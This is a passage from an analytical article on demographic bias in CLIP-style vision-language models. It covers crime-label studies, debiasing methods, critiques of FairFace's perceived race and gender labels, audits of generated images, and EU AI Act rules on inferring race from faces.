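| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

The share of Black men given any crime-related label barely changed, because "criminal" rose almost exactly as much as "suspicious person" fell. White women had the largest increase in crime-related labels overall, at 56 points. The rise in "criminal" still matters because it is arguably the worse label, but it doesn't show that the large model became more likely to link Black and Latino men with crime in general.

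The abstract also reports that non-human labels became less common with more data. But the rates in the detailed results are close to zero with both amounts of data, so any decrease was very small.

Training length and data filtering changed along with dataset size, and any of these changes could have affected the labels. The model file names indicate that the large model trained on about 32 billion pairs with the bigger dataset and about 13 billion with the smaller one, counting repeats. LAION also filtered the bigger dataset less strictly, keeping pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28 instead of 0.3.

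The differences between groups partly match LAION's captions, where crime words appear more often with men than with women, and more often with Black people than with White people. But the captions don't explain everything, because crime words appear at equally low rates with White and East Asian people, yet the large model trained on two billion pairs labeled 61 percent of White men and 29 percent of Asian men as criminals.

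### Size, amount and source of data

Al Sahili and colleagues compared CLIP with OpenCLIP to try to separate the effects of model size, the amount of training data and the data's source. They tested the models on FairFace images and on PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as offices and laboratories. The table gives their results for crime-related labels. The skew columns show Max Skew, the relative difference in how often two groups get a label. In the race columns, this is an average over pairs of races.

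| Model and training pairs | Size | FairFace: gender skew | FairFace: race skew | PATA: gender skew | PATA: race skew | FairFace: images with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million | B/32 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 1.09 | 3.59 | 8% |
| CLIP, 400 million | L/14 | 0.23 | 5.28 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 13% |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | B/32 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.69 | 6% |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | L/14 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.18 | 3% |
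| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | B/32 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.98 | 1.34 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | L/14 | 2.65 | 4.02 | 1.24 | 4.64 | 3% |

The larger CLIP model had much less gender skew than the smaller one on both image sets, FairFace and PATA. The larger OpenCLIP model had more gender skew than the smaller one in three of the four comparisons, and more race skew in all of them. The larger CLIP model had more race skew on FairFace but less on PATA.

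More data raised OpenCLIP's skew in six of eight comparisons. The paper describes the increase as consistent, but its table has two clear exceptions. In one of them, gender skew fell from 3.10 to 1.24.

When CLIP and OpenCLIP were each trained on 400 million pairs from different sources, OpenCLIP had more gender skew than CLIP in three of four comparisons and less race skew in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract, where they write that LAION, OpenCLIP's data source, improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. They consider the data source the most important of the three factors. The results in their table partly support this, because the same increase in model size had opposite effects on gender skew in CLIP and OpenCLIP.

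Some of these differences look bigger than they are because Max Skew is a relative measure. On FairFace, the large OpenCLIP model with 400 million pairs has nine times the gender skew of the large CLIP. If men and women are equally common in the test and the last column describes the same labels as the skew, CLIP would give a crime label to about 14 percent of one gender and 12 percent of the other, and OpenCLIP to 4.6 percent and 1.4 percent. The gap would be about three percentage points in both models, and OpenCLIP makes far fewer of these mistakes overall.

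### Why the studies seem to disagree

Ceschini and colleagues found that larger models were slightly fairer, but Al Sahili and colleagues found that larger OpenCLIP models usually had more skew. Both can be true because the first study measured how often gender labels were correct and the second measured which groups got harmful labels. A model can get better at separating "man" from "woman" while getting worse on the crime test, which depends on how closely "criminal" matches a face compared with the other labels on the list.

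The two studies of crime labels are harder to reconcile. Birhane and colleagues found that the large OpenCLIP model used "criminal" much more often when trained on more data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same model size with the same two amounts of data, but crime labels stayed at about 3 percent of FairFace images. The results probably differ because the studies used different labels and pictures. Birhane and colleagues used studio portraits and a list in which "human being" was the only suitable label, while Al Sahili and colleagues used varied photographs and a different set of prompts. Neither result is enough to establish how more data affects crime labels in general.

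### Removing gender or race from the prompts

Debiasing methods change a finished model, or how people use it, rather than its training data. One method, Hickmon's D3G, mixes generated pictures into the labels, but most methods aim to stop race or gender from influencing results that shouldn't depend on them. For example, a search for "a photo of a doctor" shouldn't rank men higher.

One such method, Bias Prompts, works on text embeddings alone. It starts from prompts that name the trait, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and puts their embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix A. Multiplying any text embedding by the following matrix removes everything that points in the directions of those columns:

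$$P=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the second term picks out the part to remove. A further step adjusts P to bring pairs like "male doctor" and "female doctor" together.

Applying P to the prompts that built it shows why this is a problem for demographic labels:

$$PA=A-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}(A^{\top}A)=A-A=0$$

The projection turns both "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" into a list of zeros, which has no direction and so no cosine similarity with any picture. A tester could use slightly different prompts, such as "a picture of a man", but the projection would still remove most of the difference between the two genders, and the label would depend on whatever remained.

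Bias Prompts doesn't change the image embeddings, so a linear probe trained on them would label gender as accurately as before. A user could also keep two sets of text embeddings, the original set for demographic labels and the projected set for everything else.

### Learned words and neutral prompts

Prompt Array adds a few extra tokens, the word-like units that the text encoder reads, to the start of a sensitive query. These tokens aren't real words, and they are trained to make it harder for a second program, the adversary, to predict a person's gender or race from CLIP's similarity scores. The training also aims to keep pictures matched to their captions.

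The tokens are trained to stop an adversary from predicting gender from CLIP's similarity scores. Gender labelling relies on the same scores, so tokens that stop the adversary also make labelling fail. If the tokens worked perfectly on "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", the two scores would contain no information about the person's gender.

SANER avoids this conflict by changing only prompts that don't mention the trait. It trains a small extra layer on top of the text encoder so that "a photo of a person" is equally far from the versions that say "man" and "woman". When CLIP labels gender, it still compares the same prompts with the same pictures, so SANER doesn't change those labels.

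Al Sahili and colleagues tested all three methods on crime-related labels. These are some of their FairFace results:

| Model | Method | Gender skew | Race skew | Images with a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, B/32 | none | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CLIP, B/32 | Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| CLIP, L/14 | none | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| CLIP, L/14 | Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |
| OpenCLIP, L/14, 2 billion | none | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% |
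| OpenCLIP, L/14, 2 billion | Bias Prompts | 0.79 | 6.84 | 14% |
| OpenCLIP, L/14, 2 billion | Prompt Array | 1.96 | 6.64 | 3% |
| OpenCLIP, L/14, 2 billion | SANER | 1.92 | 2.93 | 3% |

Bias Prompts cut the small CLIP's gender skew by about nine tenths, but crime labels became more than three times as common. Under the same assumptions as before, the rates for the two genders would have risen from about 5 and 11 percent to about 27 and 30 percent. Men and women were treated more equally mainly because CLIP mislabelled many more of both.

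Debiasing methods can also reduce skew for one trait while increasing it for another. In the large OpenCLIP model, Bias Prompts and Prompt Array lowered gender skew but raised race skew. SANER lowered both in that model, but it raised gender skew from 1.07 to 1.89 in the small OpenCLIP model trained on the same data. A method therefore needs to be tested on each model it is used with.

### Removing the trait from the pictures

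Subspace Projection Debiasing, from Zhao and colleagues, can also change the image embeddings. To remove race, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict race from the embeddings.
2. Find the directions that the classifier relies on and remove them from every embedding.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat.
4. Put back the same neutral value along the removed directions for every picture.

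If the rows of U are the removed directions, written as vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, an embedding x becomes

$$x''=x\,(I-U^{\top}U)+\bar{x}\,U^{\top}U$$

Here x̄ is an average over pictures that were hard for a classifier to categorize. The second term is the same for everyone, so it can't help a model tell two people apart. It is meant to keep the embeddings in the region that CLIP normally uses.

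Zhao and colleagues then trained new linear probes on FairFace embeddings to measure how much information was left. The figures are the probes' percentage accuracy with ViT-B/32.

| Directions removed | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.4 | 94.7 | 60.2 |
| 5 for race | 27.5 | 94.7 | 59.9 |
| 10 for race | 19.1 | 68.3 | 47.5 |
| 5 for gender | 71.5 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
| 10 for gender | 71.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
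| 5 for age | 69.6 | 94.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 for age | 30.8 | 55.5 | 29.6 |

Removing ten race directions from the embeddings reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 19.1 percent, about what a program would score by labeling everyone White. The debiasing succeeded, but it made the embeddings useless for labeling race.

Removing one trait can also make CLIP less accurate on others. Removing ten age directions lowered gender accuracy from 94.7 to 55.5 percent, barely above the 53 percent for always answering "man". CLIP seems to encode the traits partly in the same directions, so thoroughly removing one also removes some of the information about the others. Removing only five directions mostly avoids this.

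The experiment used probes, not prompts, but it has a clear implication for zero-shot labels. For two prompts, CLIP's choice depends only on whether this quantity is above or below zero:

$$v\cdot(t_{\text{man}}-t_{\text{woman}})$$

Classifying gender with a pair of prompts also uses a linear classifier, but its direction comes from the prompts instead of labelled examples. If a trained linear probe can hardly predict gender from the embeddings, there is little reason to expect that a pair of prompts will.

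SFID, an earlier method, replaces the 100 of 512 coordinates that best predict a trait. This lowered the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the information is spread over many coordinates. Since SFID fails to remove the trait, it leaves demographic labels almost intact.

In a test of 52 occupations and activities from FACET, Subspace Projection Debiasing with five directions lowered the demographic parity difference from 11.6 to 9.9 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The task never required the model to name anyone's race or gender, so a method could do well on it even if it left the model unable to do so. The gain is also modest compared with the reported standard deviations, which are 0.9 before debiasing and 0.8 after.

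### FairCLIP and its gender test

FairCLIP, a method from 2024, trains CLIP further instead of removing anything from its embeddings. It adds a fairness term to the usual training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_{a}d(D,D_a)$$

D is the distribution of similarities between pictures and their own captions, D_a is the same distribution for group a, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The distance d measures how much one distribution would have to change to match the other. The aim is for pictures of every group to match their captions equally well.

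Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the FairCLIP experiment, which uses CLIP to detect signs of glaucoma in medical scans. They found that FairCLIP's published code calculated the similarities differently from the original paper's description and used the test data to select the best version of the model. After they corrected the selection, the fairness term brought the groups' distributions much closer together, but the diagnoses became neither more accurate nor fairer.

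They also tested gender labels on FairFace, making this one of the few debiasing studies to measure a demographic label directly. They trained three models, all using the smallest version of CLIP, on 11,000 faces with captions that gave each person's age, race and gender. One model used ordinary training, one added the fairness term for race, and one added it for both race and age. Each model labelled FairFace's validation images with prompts such as "Image of a female person".

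The study reports AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man and woman in the right order. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and the measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between "man" and "woman".

| Faces | Ordinary training | Fairness term for race | Fairness term for race and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.12 | 98.17 | 98.15 |
| Black | 94.97 | 95.26 | 95.07 |
| White | 98.81 | 98.79 | 98.79 |
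| Middle Eastern | 99.34 | 99.29 | 99.36 |
| Aged 0–2 | 88.50 | 88.07 | 88.44 |
| Aged 30–39 | 99.48 | 99.46 | 99.47 |

The fairness term only shrank the gap between Black and White faces from 3.8 points to 3.5 at best, and the term for age didn't help with babies. Bakker and colleagues reused settings that suited the medical data, so a stronger fairness term might have helped more.

AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so these results show that a badly placed cutoff does not fully explain the gap for Black faces. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 95 percent means that even the best cutoff would label only about 88 percent of Black faces correctly. For White faces, the figure would be about 94 percent. A similar calculation for the DataComp model trained on blurred faces gave 89 and 94 percent, so two quite different models seem to have a similar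 gap.

The study also reports a demographic parity difference between races of 22 to 23 points for all three models. This figure could mislead, because FairFace's uneven mix of men and women across races would produce a difference of 18 points even if the models made no errors.

FairCLIP's goal may be the wrong one for labeling gender. A gender label depends on the gap between a picture's scores for the right and wrong prompts, but the fairness term measures only how well the picture matches its own caption. Suppose faces in one group typically score 0.27 for the right prompt and 0.26 for the wrong one, while faces in another score 0.25 and 0.22. The second group matches its captions less well but is easier to label because the gap is wider. Raising its right-prompt scores to 0.27 would satisfy the fairness term without making the first group any easier to label.

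### Finding bias inside the image encoder

A newer approach looks for the parts of a model that produce the bias. CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* that Yasser and colleagues have traced demographic bias in CLIP to individual heads. If a few heads cause most of an unwanted association, changing them might do less damage than removing whole directions from every embedding.

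But changing a sensitive part of a model doesn't necessarily help. The 2026 study tested this in models that answer questions in words. The researchers asked whether a picture showed, for example, a male nurse, then asked again with the gender reversed. During the second question, they partly replaced one layer's activity with its activity from the first question and measured how much the answer changed.

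They then tried to reduce bias by intervening in six layers of one model, LLaVA-1.5. The layers that had affected the answers most weren't reliably the best places to intervene. The correlation between a layer's effect on the answers and its effect on bias was only 0.33, and intervening in the layer with the second-largest effect on the answers barely changed bias. With only six layers, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9.

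An attention head that links nurses with women may also be one that CLIP uses to recognise women. Switching it off would then weaken the association and make gender labels less accurate, so a test of this change would need to measure both effects.

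## What do the labels measure, and what may they be used for?

FairFace's labels record the race, gender and age that strangers perceived in each photograph. Nobody asked the people in the photographs, so a model that scored 100 percent on FairFace would agree with the labellers every time but could still be wrong about the people themselves. Some papers that use the dataset mistakenly call its labels self-identified.

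### How strangers' judgements became labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo defined race by physical traits and ethnicity by shared culture. They began with the US Census Bureau's categories and split off groups such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian because these groups "look clearly distinct". They also made Latino a race because they considered it something people can judge from a face, though many classifications treat it as an ethnicity that a person of any race can have. They mention that an Asian immigrant in Latin America may be ethnically Latino, but such a person would probably be labeled Asian in FairFace.

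They also considered using skin colour, which software can measure without human judgment. But lighting changes the measurement, skin colour varies widely within each group, and in their data it didn't separate East Asian faces from White ones.

Two of the three paid workers had to agree on a label. A face fails this rule if it looks White to one worker, Latino to another and Middle Eastern to the third. A face that workers split between only two races always passes, because three votes on two options always produce a majority. Workers also had only two genders to choose from, so the rule could never reject a face because its gender looked ambiguous.

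The later recheck by hand must have removed many careless errors, but it did not cover images that the workers and the trained model had mislabeled in the same way. It may also have made the labels a little easier for classifiers to predict, because only labels that differed from the model's predictions could change.

### When an "error" is a reasonable reading

Suppose that 60 percent of onlookers would call a certain face Latino and 40 percent would call it White. The chance that at least two of three workers say "Latino" is

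$$0.6^3+3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4=0.648$$

If Kärkkäinen and Joo had hired three other workers, the same face could easily have received the other label. A classifier that always gave the label workers choose more often would score about 65 percent on faces like this, and no classifier could do better on average from the picture alone. If a fifth of the faces in a dataset were like this and the rest were clear, the best achievable score would be about 93 percent.

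FairFace gives one label per face without the votes, so nobody can say how many of its faces the workers disagreed on. In other collections, annotators disagreed most over White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so CLIP's mistakes among those groups are the least certain to be real mistakes. When CLIP labels a face "Latino" and FairFace labels it "Middle Eastern", one of the three workers may also have chosen "Latino". Disagreement among workers can't explain all of CLIP's errors, though. A linear probe learned to tell White faces from the rest with about 93 percent accuracy, so the labels are fairly consistent about which faces are White.

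The problem is worse when a classifier trained on FairFace labels new pictures, as Hickmon's did for IdenProf, because any mistake CLIP shares with that classifier counts as a correct answer. If the classifier is 72 percent accurate, as FairFace's is on its own images, a perfect model would score 72 percent, while a model that gave the same labels as the classifier, including its mistakes, would score 100.

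### Should anyone use these categories?

Critics object to the categories themselves as well as to how people apply them. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on gender-recognition software and found that nearly all of it treated gender as binary and most treated it as fixed. Keyes argues that this excludes transgender people by design. Better training data wouldn't solve that, because a photograph doesn't show how someone identifies.

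*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial gender-labelling services on Instagram pictures that people had tagged with their own gender. The services were right about 98 percent of the time for men and women who weren't transgender, but they labelled trans men as women in up to 38 percent of cases. They mislabelled every non-binary person because "male" and "female" were the only possible answers.

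CLIP accepts any label, so a tester could add "a photo of a non-binary person" to avoid forcing a choice between male and female. But CLIP would then give that label to people who resemble those typically shown in images captioned with the word, whether or not they are non-binary.

The objections to race labels are similar. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton, Smart and Smith-Loud, 2020) argues that race isn't a single fixed attribute. The race a person identifies with, the race others see, and the person's ancestry can differ, and which of them matters depends on the question. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) compared datasets and found that categories with the same name covered different faces, and that some categories excluded people who didn't fit a stereotype.

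The usual reply is that an audit can't find a disparity without categories. Without race and gender labels, nobody would know that one DataComp model mislabelled a fifth of the Black men in FairFace but fewer than one in twenty of the Black women. Self-reported labels would answer part of the objection, but collecting them requires finding people and asking them. The largest self-reported dataset in the CLIP tests described here covers 1,981 people, while FairFace has 108,501 faces.

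This reply seems right for audits, but it doesn't justify labelling people for other purposes. Perceived race is also reasonable to measure when the concern is how others treat someone, since people who discriminate act on what they see. It is a poor substitute for self-identified race in a demographic survey.

Radford and colleagues made a similar distinction when they released CLIP. They cited Keyes on the problems with such categories and explained that they used FairFace's categories to compare their results with earlier work, not to endorse them. They also warned that higher accuracy can do harm, because a company that sees better results for a group might use facial recognition more, in ways that affect that group most. In its documentation for CLIP, OpenAI rules out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performs. Gadre and colleagues likewise ran the DataComp tests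 to look for bias and did not endorse using their models to classify people.

### Counting people in generated pictures

Social scientists and marketing firms have long used face classifiers to estimate who is in a set of photographs. Today the classifiers are also commonly used to audit image generators. A researcher asks a generator for "a carpenter" many times, runs a classifier on the faces, and counts the labels. The people in these images aren't real and can't report how they identify, so perceived labels are the only kind available. Perceived labels also suit an audit, which aims to find out what viewers will see.

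Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön made 4,500 pictures with each generator for each method they tested. Their prompts named one of 30 occupations and asked for two to four people, without mentioning race or gender. They used FairFace's classifier for the counts and measured imbalance with a deviation ratio:

$$\text{DR}=\max_c\frac{\lvert s_c-1/C\rvert}{1-1/C}$$

Here s_c is the share of faces with label c, and C is the number of labels. The ratio is 0 if all labels are equally common and 1 if every face has the same label. For FLUX without any correction, the ratio was 0.748 for race and 0.608 for gender. With four races and two genders, one race made up about 81 percent of the faces and one gender about 80 percent. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the shares were about 71 percent for race and 68 percent for gender.

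A correction can balance the races across all pictures while making the people within each picture less varied. Embedding Arithmetic, an existing correction, lowered FLUX's race ratio to 0.079, with each race making up between 19 and 31 percent of the faces, but it did this by pushing everyone in a picture towards the same group. The researchers scored the mix of people within each picture from 0, if they all had the same race and gender, to 1, if they were as varied as possible. That score fell from 0.524 to 0.285.

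Their own method steers each person separately and raised the score to 0.794. When 65 raters compared its pictures side by side with those from each alternative, they judged its pictures more diverse nearly nine times out of ten, so in this case the classifier's counts agree with human judgment.

Labelling errors can distort such counts badly. If a classifier correctly labels a share r of White faces and wrongly labels a share f of other faces as White, a collection with a true White share π will appear to have the share

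$$q=r\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

At the error rates implied by CLIP's 2021 results (r = 0.583 and f = 0.087), a collection that is 90 percent White would appear to be 53 percent White. A researcher who knows r and f can solve the equation for π and correct the count. This works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the collection as on the test faces, so someone counting generated faces needs to test it on generated faces.

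### The October 2026 check

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön ran such a test in their October 2026 study. They had both generators draw groups of two to four people who all shared one race and gender, with prompts such as "a group of three Black women". They kept a picture only if a face detector found the right number of faces. That left 1,832 faces, and the correct label for each was whatever the prompt had asked for. They then compared three classifiers:

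| Classifier | Race | Race: answers outside the four categories | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace's classifier | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

CLIP's and FairFace's classifier scores on race are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about one point. The true margin is probably wider, because faces in the same picture tend to resemble each other.

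The test's design explains much of why CLIP scored so much higher than it does on photographs of real people. The four races were White, Black, Asian and Indian, though the researchers acknowledge that the range of races and genders is broader. By the counts Krishnan and colleagues list, the two groups left out, Latino and Middle Eastern people, make up about 26 percent of FairFace's validation images. CLIP would have no correct label for them in a four-race list, so even if it were 95.3 percent accurate on everyone else, its overall score would drop to about 71 percent. The test also put all East and Southeast Asian people in one category, so confusing the two groups, another common error, did not lower CLIP's score.

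Using the prompt as the correct answer also makes the task easier, because image generators tend to produce faces that clearly fit the prompt, while many real faces don't clearly fit one category. The generators use CLIP's text encoders, but that probably isn't the main reason CLIP scored high, because FairFace's classifier has no connection to CLIP and scored just as high.

However, the 95.3 percent figure could be slightly too low for these faces, because a generator may have failed to follow part of its prompt. If it drew an Asian woman instead of an Indian one, a classifier that labelled her Asian would be marked wrong.

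The three classifiers also agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.94 out of a possible 1, which the researchers take as an independent check on their results. The classifiers did label these faces in much the same way, but if most of the faces were easy to classify, agreement would be high however the classifiers labeled the hard ones.

The check is good evidence for the study's own purpose, which is sorting generated faces into four groups. But the test faces came from prompts that named a race, while the audited faces came from prompts that named only an occupation. The audited faces may be less typical of any group and harder to label.

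### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems that label people by race, but the ban does not extend to labelling by sex or age. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits "biometric categorisation systems" that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their beliefs about religion, philosophy or politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 to anyone who sells or uses such a system. A shop that ran CLIP on its security cameras to label customers by race would very likely break the ban, however accurate the labels were.

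*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists five conditions that a system must meet to fall under the ban. Among other things, the system must categorise individuals based on their biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. Generated faces that depict no real person therefore seem to fall outside the ban, so audits of image generators would be free to count them by race.

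The ban also has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. Recital 30, part of the Act's introductory text, repeats the condition of lawful acquisition. The law firm Freshfields says in *EU AI Act unpacked 28* that the exception is meant to help make datasets representative and prevent bias. Adding race labels to test images for an audit of CLIP would fit that purpose. Whether pictures collected from the web count as lawfully acquired is a separate question of data protection law. Another exception covers categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

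Sex and age are not on the banned list, but Recital 16 names both as examples of biometric categories, so a system that infers them from faces can still count as biometric categorisation. It may also be "high-risk", a class of permitted systems that must meet requirements such as documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

Inferring age or gender doesn't usually make a system high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Under the heading for biometric categorisation, only characteristics that EU data protection law treats as sensitive make a system high-risk, and age and gender aren't among them. The Commission gives the example of software that estimates age to keep children off gambling sites, which isn't high-risk under this heading. Border cameras that infer age and gender aren't either, but they could be high-risk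 under another heading if officials use the results to assess the risk that travellers pose.

Under the draft, inferring a person's race is banned, while inferring their ethnic origin is high-risk. The Commission doesn't explain in the draft how to tell the two apart. That could be difficult with FairFace's categories, because "Latino" is a race under Kärkkäinen and Joo's definition but an ethnicity under many others.

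| What a system infers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The race of individual people, from their faces | Banned, with the exceptions below |
| Race, to label or filter a lawfully acquired dataset | Exempt from the ban, though it may be high-risk |
| Race, in the categorising of biometric data for law enforcement | Exempt from the ban, though it may be high-risk |
| Ethnic origin | High-risk under the draft guidelines |
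| Sex or age | Not banned, and not high-risk as biometric categorisation under the draft, but other headings may apply |

The European Commission invited comments on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared. Classifying a use as high-risk doesn't make it lawful, because data protection and other laws still apply.

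The high-risk rules aren't in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for biometric systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment added bans on AI-made sexual images but left the ban on inferring race unchanged.

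It also eased the rules on using sensitive data, such as people's race or ethnic origin, to look for bias. Previously, the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a now also allows it for providers and users of other AI systems and models, where the bias could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must protect the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

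They must also show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The October 2026 check helps show this for tests of how CLIP labels real people, because generated faces in four categories leave out the people who are hardest for CLIP to label.
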